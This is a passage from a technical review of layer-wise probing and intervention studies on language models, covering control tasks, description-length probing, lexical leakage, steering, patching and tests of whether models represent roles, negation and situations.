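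The format of the input had a larger effect. A probe for sentence length relied mostly on the middle layers of BERT. When Kuznetsov gave BERT two sentences at once and had the probe predict which was longer, the probe also put weight on layers 8 to 10. Comparing lengths doesn't require understanding either sentence, so when a two-sentence task such as deciding whether one sentence follows from the other shows a late peak, some of the depth may come from giving the model two sentences at once.

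### How much the probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang's main example of a control task was for parts of speech, which have 45 labels in their data. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary one of these labels at random, and the word keeps that label in every sentence. "Dog" might always be an adverb and "quickly" always a plural noun. Since there is no rule to discover, the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label.

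Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 0.90 on the real task and 0.75 on the control has a selectivity of 0.15, while one that scores 0.85 and 0.55 has a selectivity of 0.30. The second probe is less accurate, but memorised words can explain less of its accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, a recurrent model from 2018, and an untrained model of the same kind. "Network" in the table means a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

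| Hidden states | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On layer 1, the larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but more than 21 on the control. Reducing the probe's hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

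The linear probes do better on layer 1 when measured by accuracy, but on layer 2 when measured by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in layer 1, which is closer to the input, so the probe there can rely on memorised words. If this holds for transformers, memorisation will tend to inflate scores in the early layers and make a property seem to arise at an earlier layer than it does.

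### Controls that measure different things

Tikhomirova and Wulff's results also depended on the measure. In their encoders, the last fifth of the layers contained 29.66% of the best layers by R² but only 7.41% by selectivity. However, they used a different control, in which they shuffled the ratings among the words and tested the probe on words it had not seen, so memorising the training words could not help.

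The R² on this control ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. A negative R² means that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Because selectivity is the R² on the real labels minus the R² on the control, it increases as the probe does worse on random labels. For example, a layer with an R² of 0.50 and a control R² of −0.05 would have a selectivity of 0.55. A layer with 0.48 and −0.15 would have a higher selectivity, 0.63, although its predictions are slightly worse.

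Controls can also target a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses hidden states from models' step-by-step reasoning, in which earlier positions were more likely to have a positive label. One control shuffles the labels only among hidden states at the same position, so a probe that relied on position alone would do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels. At the layers the study focuses on, all 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

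The same method would work for the order of events. Researchers could shuffle the labels "earlier" and "later" among sentences with the same order of mention. If a probe then did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, the difference would have to come from something other than order of mention.

Controls matter more for larger models, because their hidden states have more entries and give the probe more weights to memorise with. Diera and Scherp's "random controls" were pairs of unrelated words, such as "dog" and "table", for which "no relation" was the correct label, so they don't test how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. The best accuracy on these pairs rose from 55% in Pythia-70M to 68% in GPT-2 and 93% in Llama, which shows that the probes became better at recognising unrelated words.

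### Objections to control tasks

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, which would make it the worst probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states cannot contain the answers to a control task. Hidden states identify words, and the word determines the control label.

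Pimentel et al. (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The ideal probe for such a task memorises the vocabulary and assigns the most frequent label to new words. A high control score therefore shows that a probe could have memorised words, but not whether it did so on the real task.

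### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Accuracy also hides how many examples a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. In one version, the sender transmits the first few labels without help, and both sides train the same probe on them. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels and blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the total is

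L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct labels after training on the first tᵢ. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one is expensive.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no labels, which would take 1,000 bits without a probe:

| Labels | Layer A, bits per label | Layer B, bits per label |
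|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101–500 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total bits | 280 | 520 |

After training on 500 examples, the probes perform equally well, so a depth profile based on their final scores would show no difference. The description length shows that the property is much easier to learn from layer A. Memorisation also increases the description length, because a probe that learns word by word needs extra bits for every new word. Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's data and a type of probe with low selectivity, and argue that their method doesn't need the tuning required to make such a probe selective.

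Neither description length nor selectivity detects a shortcut that is easy to learn. A probe for event order that reads only order of mention would need few examples and do badly on random labels, so it would have a short description length and high selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the target property.

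### Should the probe be as strong as possible?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea that a probe should be simple. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much the hidden state **h** reduces the uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; **h**) = H(T) − H(T | **h**)

Here H(T) is the average number of bits needed for the label alone, and H(T | **h**) is the number still needed when **h** is known. No probe can use fewer than H(T | **h**) bits per label on average, so subtracting the number it uses from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information **h** contains about the label. Suppose that for a balanced yes-or-no label, where H(T) is 1 bit, a linear probe uses 0.6 bits and a larger network uses 0.1. The linear probe then gives a lower bound of 0.4 bits, and the network gives one of 0.9. On this view, the probe that uses the fewest bits always gives the best estimate,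 whatever its size.

The argument is sound, but depth profiles are usually used to study a different question. Later layers can't add information to the input, as with Alain and Bengio's photographs, so a perfect probe that read all the tokens would have a depth profile that could only stay level or fall. The information at a single token can still increase, because attention brings it in from other tokens.

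If a probe that reads the whole sentence becomes more accurate at deeper layers, that is because the probe is limited. A claim such as "roles are decodable from layer 8" is therefore incomplete unless it names the type of probe. For example, a small network can always identify the doctor's role from the doctor's position and the sentence's voice alone, but a linear probe can't.

### Verbs and templates that leak the answer

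Researchers often generate probing sentences by putting verbs and nouns into templates. Suppose they combine 100 verbs with 10 templates and set aside a random 200 of the 1,000 sentences for testing. The probe cannot succeed by memorising whole sentences, because the test sentences are not in the training set, but nearly every test verb will also have occurred in training. The probe can therefore classify a test sentence containing "break" correctly by remembering the label of "break", a problem called lexical leakage.

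Splitting by verb puts all the sentences with a given verb in either the training set or the test set, and splitting by template does the same for constructions. Doing both leaves few sentences for testing. With 100 verbs and 10 templates, training on 80 verbs and 8 templates gives 640 training sentences and 40 test sentences. The other 320 combine a training verb with a test template or the reverse, so they have to be left out. An accuracy of 80% on 40 sentences has a standard error of about 6 points. It helps to repeat the experiment with different verbs and templates held out, as Denning and colleagues did with pairs of constructions.

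Diera and Scherp split their data by word, so no word in the test pairs had appeared in training. All the pairs appeared in the same three templates, such as "A and B are connected". They then tested the Llama probes on two new formats. The table shows accuracy averaged over the relations:

| Format of the test pairs | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Templates from training | 72% | 84% |
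| "A occurs with B" | 47% | 92% |
| "A B" | 55% | 74% |

The average over layers fell by 17 to 25 points, so the new formats changed the profile much more than the best-layer scores suggest. Diera and Scherp conclude that the information is still there and the probes are just miscalibrated. The 92% is weak support for this because the best layer can differ between relations. If a probe labelled almost every pair at some layer as opposites, it would score close to 100% on opposites at that layer.

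Reversing the words was a harder test. Swapping "dog" and "beagle" turns a general-to-specific pair into a specific-to-general one, so the label should change. A probe that relied only on which words occurred would give both orders the same label. For pairs that were originally general-to-specific, accuracy fell from 89% to 65% in Llama and from 74% to 45% in GPT-2. For pairs that were originally specific-to-general, it fell by only 7 to 9 points across the three models. A pair of sentences with the roles reversed tests a role probe in the same way.

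Diera and Scherp also found that altering parts of the hidden states could change the probe's answer, especially in Llama. They did not measure the effect on the model's predictions, so this result too is about the probe.

### The best layer of a flat curve

Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% at each of twelve layers and the test set has 200 sentences. Each measured score then has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If the twelve errors were independent, the highest score would be almost 85% on average, and chance would determine which layer produced it. In practice the errors are correlated, because every layer is tested on the same sentences, but small differences between layers can still determine which one scores highest.

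As one check, Diera and Scherp drew new test sets at random from their existing test set for word relations and found the best layer each time. The best layers varied widely, most of all for synonyms, and followed no consistent order across the models.

They also calculated a centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy, and found it near the middle of the network for every relation and model. The formula makes this almost inevitable. Consider a profile over twelve layers that rises steadily from 60% at the first to 70% at the last, and express depth from 0 (first layer) to 1 (last layer):

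| Measure | Depth |
|---|---|
| Centre of mass of the accuracies | 0.52 |
| Centre of mass after subtracting the lowest accuracy | 0.70 |
| Best layer | 1.00 |

The rise barely affects the first measure, because every layer gets a weight of at least 60. Tikhomirova and Wulff used a version of the second, which responds to differences between layers but also magnifies noise when the curve is nearly flat. Like the expected layer, the number means little without the curve it was computed from.

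### Questions to ask of a layer-wise claim

1. Which token did the probe read? In a decoder, had all the relevant words occurred by then?
2. Did the researchers use one hidden state or an average, and does the other choice give a similar profile?
3. Would the label change if the two participants or events swapped places?
4. Is the probe linear, and how well does it do on a control that preserves the most likely shortcut?
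5. Were the verbs, nouns and templates in the test new to the probe?
6. Does "depth" mean the best layer, the first good layer or a weighted average?
7. How much does that depth vary with different test sentences or random seeds?

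## Does the model use what the probe decodes?

Even a well-designed probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe decodes. Suppose the first two entries of a hidden state both record the role of "doctor", as +1 for agent and −1 for patient. A probe on the first entry identifies the role every time, even if the later layers use only the second entry or neither. To find out what the model uses, researchers need to intervene by changing hidden states and checking whether the output changes.

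### Erasing, adding and replacing

For the prompt "The doctor called the lawyer. The call came from the", the output to measure is the model's score for "doctor" minus its score for "lawyer". There are three main ways to change a hidden state **h** at a chosen token and layer.

The first is to erase a direction. If **w** holds the probe's weights, rescaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

**h**′ = **h** − (**w** · **h**) **w**

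The dot product of **h**′ and **w** is zero, so the probe now gives every sentence the same score. The remaining layers run as usual. If the model no longer gives "doctor" the higher probability, its prediction may have depended on the erased information, or the change may have damaged the hidden state. Researchers therefore also erase random directions for comparison.

Adding a direction, often called steering, pushes the hidden state towards one label:

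**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

The vector **v** has length 1, and α is the strength of the push. **v** can come from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of sentences. For a small push, the output changes by about α(**g** · **v**), where **g** lists how strongly the output responds to each entry of the hidden state. In the example with two copies of the role, the probe's direction is (1, 0) and **g** points along (0, 1), so the push has no effect. A very large α can change the output just because it creates a hidden state unlike any the model normally produces.

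Patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run, doesn't require a probe. The researcher runs the model on "The lawyer called the doctor", stores the hidden state at the full stop, and inserts it at the same token and layer while the model processes the original prompt. If the model now answers "lawyer", the inserted state contains something that affects the answer. This could be the roles or the order of the two nouns, since both differ between the sentences. If nothing changes, the model may still use the roles, because later tokens can attend to "doctor", "called" and "lawyer" directly. The same swap could test a single attention head, such as the one in BERT that tracks the giver.

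### When erasing removes the wrong thing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues developed the best-known erasure method. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, erased the direction it used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could predict the property, then measured how much worse BERT predicted words. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

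Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) object in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that the erased directions may not be the ones that encode the property. They prove that a probe is likely to use other, correlated features even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Erasing the directions the probe uses can therefore leave some of the property in place and remove other information that the model needs.

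For example, suppose a noun's hidden state has two entries. The first is +1 for an agent and −1 for a patient, and the second is +1 for a living being and −1 for a thing. In the probe's training sentences, every agent is alive and every patient is a thing. A probe with a penalty on large weights will use both entries equally, so erasing its direction has these effects:

| Sentence | Noun | Before | After |
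|---|---|---|---|
| The chef chopped the onion. | chef | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| The chef chopped the onion. | onion | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| The onion chopped the chef. | onion | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| The onion chopped the chef. | chef | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

In the ordinary sentence, the erasure removes both the noun's role and whether it is alive, so either loss could explain any mistakes the model then makes. In the unusual sentence, the erasure removes nothing. Repeating the procedure doesn't solve the problem. If the training data also contain a few unusual sentences, a second round finds the role in what is left and erases that direction too, leaving (0, 0) for every noun. Training the probe on people who could fill either role, such as doctors and lawyers, avoids this particular confusion.

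### Moving a word to another role in GPT-OSS

The strongest evidence that a model uses something like roles comes from a more precise intervention than shifting the hidden state along one probe direction. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) started from the same idea as Zhang and McCoy, that a hidden state is a sum of words bound to roles by tensor products. They applied it to GPT-OSS 20B on three tasks involving arithmetic, logic and computer code, and three that involved rewriting a sentence in the passive, in the present tense or as a question.

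For each layer, they fitted a vector of 100 numbers for every word (the "filler"), a vector of 50 numbers for every role, and a linear transformation **W** that turns the combined grids into a vector the size of a hidden state. They chose all these values to match GPT-OSS's hidden states as closely as possible. In the scheme that worked best, each token's state contains that token and all earlier ones. A role combines the grammatical position of a word with that of the token whose state contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", "spy" is always the subject, but its role vector at "helped" differs from its role vector at "poet".

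As a first test, the researchers replaced GPT-OSS's hidden states for the input with the fitted sums, at every layer. Average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task. They then edited parts of the real hidden states. To turn "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into "The polite economists stopped the tourists", they subtracted "polite" in its old role and added it in its new one:

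**h**′ = **h** − **W**(**f**(polite) ⊗ **r**(object adjective)) + **W**(**f**(polite) ⊗ **r**(subject adjective))

They did this at every layer and at every token whose state should contain the word. If the edit works, GPT-OSS rewrites the sentence in the present tense as "The polite economists stop the tourists", even though "polite" came before "tourists" in its input. This kind of edit succeeded in 98.0% of trials for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. The average success rate was 90.3% across all 31 types of edit in the six tasks, with 100 trials of each.

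The formula also suggests why adding one fixed direction may work poorly for roles. The change equals **W**(**f**(polite) ⊗ [**r**(subject adjective) − **r**(object adjective)]), so it differs for every word. Averaging it over many words gives the right change for an average word, but not for any particular word.

To check that the fitted vectors did not just memorise every combination of word and role, McCoy and colleagues also left some combinations out of the fitting and tested whether the sums could still stand in for the model's states. If three words in a sentence are in new roles, a random guess at their order has a one in six chance of being right. The sums did substantially better than guessing on every task except arithmetic.

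When the researchers edited only the target word's token, replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less well. Structural information therefore seems to be spread over several tokens, so a probe on a single token may miss some of it. The full stop may also be a poor place to look for roles. In seven open-weight models, word positions counted from both ends of the sentence described the full stop's hidden state better than grammatical positions did. This adds to the doubt about whether Zhang and McCoy's probes decode roles or word order.

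Edits to GPT-OSS worked when they followed sentence structure and mostly failed when they followed only linear order, so word order doesn't explain their success. But the roles are grammatical positions, and every input sentence in the language tasks has an active main clause. The edits replaced words or moved modifiers, so they don't test whether GPT-OSS represents agents the same way in active and passive sentences. The study is also a preprint from one team, and GPT-OSS is the only large model whose own answers the researchers tried to change.

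### Directions that are readable but have little effect

Adding a probe's direction can fail even when the probe is almost perfect. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. Its four kinds of task concerned answer format, so none directly involves roles, polarity, cause or time. By step 1,000 of 143,000, a linear probe separated the two labels with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. The models' own answers took much longer to develop. In the largest model, the AUROC of the answer score rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training.

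Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state at the same place the probe had read. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was no clearer than that of random directions. Of the five exceptions, one shifted the answer the right way and four shifted it the wrong way, all four within the first 2,000 steps. At this threshold, chance alone would produce about two exceptions in 48 comparisons.

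"Before" in Xun's title therefore means earlier in training, not at an earlier layer, and the study doesn't show that the directions ever became reliably effective. The size of the push also complicates the comparison. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the hidden state's component along the probe direction was typically 0.038 at step 1,000 and 2.16 at the end, so a push of length 1 was about 26 times the natural size at first but less than half of it later. Xun reports that pushes of other strengths made no difference either. But in the two largest models, the noise in a single measurement was greater than the largest effect in the study, so a small real effect could easily have been missed. Xun, the sole author, considers a repetition on two OLMo 2 models only weak support.

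A comparison of decoding and steering that does include polarity gave more positive results. In *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026) gave four decoder models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters a premise and a hypothesis, and asked whether the premise supports the hypothesis. For example, "The company hired three new engineers last month" supports "The company hired new engineers". They altered the hypothesis in six ways, including negating it ("did not hire") and using an opposite ("fired"), with 300 pairs for each. They left out changes to cause and time because these would require altering several parts of a sentence or depend on background knowledge.

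A linear classifier received the last-token hidden state for the altered pair minus the one for the original pair. It identified which of the six changes had been made with 84.8% to 99% accuracy at the best layers, against about 17% for guessing. However, the two inputs were nearly identical and negation always introduces a negation word, so the classifier could have recognised negation from that word alone.

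Aljaafari and colleagues steered the models with several directions, including the average difference for each type of change. They scaled each direction to length 1 and multiplied it by 5, 10 or 20. Steering changed the answers of three of the models but almost never changed those of Gemma 3 4B, although that model kept the types of change most distinct. Pushes of length 0.5 to 2 were much less effective, so Xun's push of length 1 might have been too weak for these models as well.

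A push at the last token may also change the answer directly, without acting on the negation. The model produces its answer from the hidden state there, so a direction for negation could simply make "contradiction" more likely. It would then also affect hypotheses with opposites, since they contradict the premise too. The directions for negation had the smallest effect on other types of change, which is evidence against this explanation, but a direction with little effect on anything would give the same result.

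Even a direction that affects the output may not have the same effect in every prompt. In *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, Shu (2026) gave GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", followed by a question about one of the two people. At each model's middle layer, part of the hidden state depended on whether the two colours matched. This part was mostly the same whichever person the question was about.

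Shu erased it and added a direction estimated from other names in its place. This brought the models' preferences closer to their original values than random or reversed directions did. But the same vector, added to Qwen2.5 at the same strength, raised the preference for the correct colour by 0.0030 in one set of prompts and lowered it by 0.0022 in another set with different wording and colours. In the formula for small pushes, **v** was the same but **g** had changed, because the later layers responded differently.

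Later layers can cancel part of an effect. In Llama, paths through some late attention layers contributed −0.0127 per unit of the push, while paths through both attention and feed-forward layers contributed +0.0060. With two smaller contributions, the total was −0.0074. These effects are all tiny, and they come from a paper with a single author, Shu. You can also know whether two colours match without knowing who is red, so the experiment covers only one part of how people are bound to colours.

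### Middle layers that favour the wrong answer

If middle layers temporarily favour a wrong answer, a model could still depend on its late layers to get a role right. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, looked for such cases in pairs of sentences that differ in polarity or in who is agent and who is patient. At each layer ℓ, Deng used the logit lens to calculate the margin m between the scores of two candidate answers, then subtracted one sentence's margin from the other's:

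D(ℓ) = m₁(ℓ) − m₂(ℓ)

A layer unaffected by "not" would give both sentences the same margin, so D would be zero. If D is positive at the last layer, a negative D at an earlier layer means that the difference between the sentences shifts the answers in the wrong direction there. Deng calls the largest such reversal between 25% and 90% depth the "wrong-dip".

The logit lens can mislead, so Deng also inserted middle-layer hidden states into a neutral prompt and checked which answer the model gave. The two methods sometimes disagreed widely. For one Llama model, the wrong-dip was 0.72 with the logit lens but only 0.023 with the inserted states.

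With inserted states, the wrong-dip in Qwen2.5 3B and 7B and Llama 3 8B was 0.27 to 0.47 for roles and 0.16 to 0.23 for negation. Deng says in the introduction that the effect was three to six times as large for roles, but these ranges only allow a ratio between about 1.2 (0.27 / 0.23) and 2.9 (0.47 / 0.16).

Deng then switched off the contributions of the last 15% of layers in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's answer changed for 29.3% of the role pairs with the largest wrong-dips, compared with 3.4% of those with the smallest. For negation, the figures were 11.0% and 0%. This supports the idea that late layers correct some answers.

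The negative D in the middle layers might come from a bias towards the noun mentioned last, rather than from assigning the roles wrongly. In a role-reversed pair, that noun changes with the roles, so the bias could make D negative even if the layers don't represent agent and patient. Testing passive sentences would help to distinguish the two explanations. Like Xun and Shu, Deng worked alone, and no independent replication is known.

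### Do probes and interventions point to the same layers?

The studies rarely allow a fair comparison between the layers where a probe can decode information and the layers where changing that information affects the model's output. Zhou and colleagues measured both in their experiments on negation, which the table includes.

| Study | Where information was readable | Where the intervention took place |
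|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | "Not" or "indeed", by 13% depth | Attention, with the sharpest loss of accuracy around 44% |
| McCoy and colleagues | Roles and words fitted at every layer | All layers at once |
| Xun | One chosen place in each model | The same place |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | Types of change most distinct at 59% to 97% | Each layer in turn |
| Shu | Matching colours, at 50% | 50% |
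| Deng | Wrong answer for roles favoured as late as 53% to 64% | Last 15% of layers |

Zhou and colleagues' probe and intervention point to different layers, but the results are consistent because the probe read the negated phrase and the intervention affected the last token. Information can reach the phrase early and stay there until attention carries its effect to the last token in a later layer.

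Other studies' designs don't allow a comparison between layers. Xun and Shu changed the hidden state at the place they had chosen to read, so their results can't show whether another layer would have worked better. McCoy and colleagues assumed the same roles at every layer and edited all the layers together. The edits worked, which shows that GPT-OSS uses the structure somewhere, but some layers may contain only part of it.

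Deng's readings and intervention cover different parts of the network, which is expected if late layers correct earlier ones. The clearest mismatch between readings and interventions is in Gemma 3 4B. Aljaafari and colleagues found that types of change were most distinct in this model at 82% to 94% depth, but adding the directions for these types had almost no effect on its answers at any layer.

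## Do decodable roles, polarity, cause and time add up to a represented situation?

A model could encode every role, denial, cause and time relation in a text without encoding how they fit together. Compare "The guard left but the nurse did not" with "The nurse left but the guard did not". Suppose the hidden state at the full stop is just a sum of four parts:

**h** = **v**(guard as agent) + **v**(nurse as agent) + **v**(someone left) + **v**(someone did not leave)

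The sum is the same for both sentences, so no probe could recover who left from it, even though separate probes for agents and for polarity would always be correct.

### What a situation representation has to do

In psychology, a situation model is a reader's representation of what a text describes, as opposed to its wording. In 1998, Rolf Zwaan and Gabriel Radvansky distinguished five kinds of information in such models: time, space, cause, the characters' goals and the participants. The text doesn't state all of this information. For example, a reader of "the fish ate the worm" can guess that the fish was hungry and that the worm is now dead, as Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*. Roles, cause and time cover three of the five kinds. Polarity isn't one of the five, but it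 determines whether an event belongs in the situation.

A hidden state has to meet four demands to count as a representation of the situation:

| Demand | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Each participant goes with the right event and role. | The guard left and the nurse stayed. |
| Sameness under rewording | A change of wording alone makes no difference. | "The nurse stayed, but the guard left." |
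| Updating | Later sentences change what is recorded. | "Then the guard came back." |
| Use | The model relies on the record in later answers. | "Who is in the building?" |

A probe on single sentences can test binding if the sentences come in pairs that swap the participants. It can also test whether the representation stays the same under rewording if the test sentences use constructions absent from the probe's training data. It can't test whether the representation updates, which requires at least two sentences, or whether the model uses it, which requires an intervention.

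### Beakers, chests and keys

Li and colleagues came close to testing all four demands. They used BART and T5, two transformers in which an encoder reads a text and a decoder continues it. They fine-tuned the models on instructions for draining, pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and on text from a game in which a player explores rooms and moves objects. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe to predict which statements about each entity, such as "the chest is open", were true at the end of the text.

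The table shows how often the probe got everything right about one entity (or one pair of entities), and how often it got everything right about the whole situation. The last two rows show results from guessing without a language model.

| | Beakers: entity | Beakers: situation | Game: entity | Game: situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
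| Untrained model | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

T5 does better than every baseline, mostly because of its pretraining rather than the fine-tuning. But its scores for whole situations are much lower than those for entities, because errors compound. In a puzzle with seven beakers, a probe that is right about each beaker 75.5% of the time would get only 0.755⁷ ≈ 14% of situations entirely right if its errors were independent. Probing only the last mention of each object raised the score for whole situations in the game to 58.6%.

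The beaker probe read the opening description, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", yet it predicted what the beaker contained after all the instructions. It could do this because the encoder, like BERT, attends to the whole text. That also limits what the experiment shows about updating. An encoder reprocesses the entire text whenever someone adds a sentence, so its hidden states can reflect the final situation without the model having revised an earlier record. A decoder would have to record the update at a later token.

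To test whether the models use the information a probe can decode, Li and colleagues took two texts with the same opening. The first beaker was emptied in one text, and the second beaker in the other. In the first text, they replaced the hidden states for the second beaker's description with those from the other text. This combined two empty beakers, which neither text described. T5's next instruction was then compatible with both being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unaltered texts. BART's figure rose to 57.7%, from 20.4% and 16.1%. This is good evidence that the decoder relies on those hidden states to keep track of the beakers. It doesn't show that the decoder relies on the directions the probe found, because the intervention replaced the complete states.

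### Relations as distances and directions

In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) tried to read a whole network of relations from a decoder. Their texts described objects on a grid, the order of unknown numbers, family trees, metro lines, and people who follow or help one another. The last kind involves roles, as in "The pilot follows the teacher. The farmer is helped by the teacher." Each network had many descriptions, with the sentences in random order and a random choice between "follows" and "is followed by."

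After each description, the researchers added a question that named everyone in a fixed order, such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and read the hidden states at those names. By then the model had processed the whole description. The fixed order also stopped the probe from treating two names as related just because they appeared close together.

The probe is a matrix **B** that maps the difference between two hidden states to a smaller space:

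**δ**ᵢⱼ = **B**(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)

The length of **δ**ᵢⱼ should show how many relations separate i from j in the network, and its direction should show the type of relation. Training adjusts **B** together with one direction per type. For "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt", a perfect result could put the ball at (0, 0), the plane at (1, 0) and the shirt at (0, 1):

| Pair | **δ** | Length | Steps in the network | Relation |
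|---|---|---|---|---|
| plane, ball | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | right of |
| shirt, ball | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | on top of |
| shirt, plane | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 | none stated |

Only the ranking of the lengths matters, so a length of 1.41 is good enough for two steps. Such a code is attractive because it can capture relations that the text doesn't state. In the last row, the difference between the positions of the shirt and the plane places the shirt above and to the left of the plane, though the text never compares them.

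Diego-Simón and colleagues scored the probe by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation in Llama 3 8B on networks absent from training peaked at about 0.80 for distance and 0.50 to 0.70 for type, around layers 12 to 15 (38% to 47% depth). It was near zero in an untrained model. Scores fell only a little with new relation words, such as "pursues" instead of "follows", and more with new names. Probes trained on the grid descriptions also worked on freer descriptions of grids, including some in Italian, Spanish and French. The researchers didn't test freer descriptions of the other four kinds of network.

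Binding is therefore decodable across active and passive wording, but only in small networks. With two more people, the score for the type of relation fell by more than half. The geometry also doesn't suit many ordinary stories. Suppose "A helps B" means **δ** from B to A points along a direction **p**. If B also helps A, the opposite vector would have to point along **p** too, which is impossible. If A helps both B and C, then B and C must lie in the same direction and at the same distance from A, which puts them at the same point. Diego-Simón and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and built their networks to avoid such cases.

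They also tested whether the model uses a relation's direction, by adding it to the hidden state of the word that correctly answered a question. Adding the direction raised the probability of the correct answer and subtracting it lowered that probability, most strongly in the middle layers. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction, but adding it might just have made that word more prominent. A stricter test would add the direction to a wrong candidate and check whether the model then gives that candidate as its answer.

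A similar result for space is less informative about binding. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) probed the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. However, "The table is above the cup" has the same label, so a probe can identify the relation from the word "above" alone.

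Tehenan and colleagues also tested whether relations add like vectors, so that "above" plus "right" gives "diagonally above and to the right". At layer 24, the angle between the sum and the mean hidden state for the combined relation averaged 67°. It fell to 6° after they reduced the hidden states to a few dimensions. Relations therefore add this way in a small part of the hidden state, but not in most of the rest.

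### One word that changes who "he" is

Yamakoshi and colleagues looked for situation models without training a probe. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul, but if the last word is "available", "he" is George. A reader has to know what calling someone involves to work this out, because grammar alone doesn't determine who "he" is. The researchers ran both sentences through the largest version of ALBERT, patched one token at a time, layer by layer, from one sentence to the other, and measured how much each patch shifted the model's preference between the two names.

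Replacing the state at the last word had a large effect in the early layers, but the effect began to fade around layer 9 of 12. Words such as "tried to call" began to have an effect at layer 7, and the two names at layer 9. In a control, Yamakoshi and colleagues made one candidate plural, so that "weren't" or "wasn't" gave the answer, and hid the words about success or availability. The effect was then largest at the pronoun from layer 7 onward. Replacing a word with a synonym had no significant effect at any layer.

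Information about the last word evidently takes a longer route through the sentence when the answer depends on world knowledge. A situation model would explain this, but so would a learned association between being called and being available. Yamakoshi and colleagues claim only that a model that gets both sentences right behaves as if it had a situation model.

### Finding a fact by its place in the text

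Given "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", a model could answer a question about Bob by looking for the fact about Bob or by looking for the second fact. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, a single-author paper, argues that language models do the latter. At a suitable layer, the hidden state at the end of the question is approximately

**h** ≈ **c** + **a**ₚ

where **c** depends on the text and **a**ₚ depends only on p, the place of the relevant fact in the order of mention. Zhou calls **a**ₚ a fact address. Switching from a question about Alice to one about Bob changes the state by **a**₂ − **a**₁. If the text mentions Bob's pear first, the same switch changes it by **a**₁ − **a**₂, the exact opposite, even though everyone still eats the same thing.

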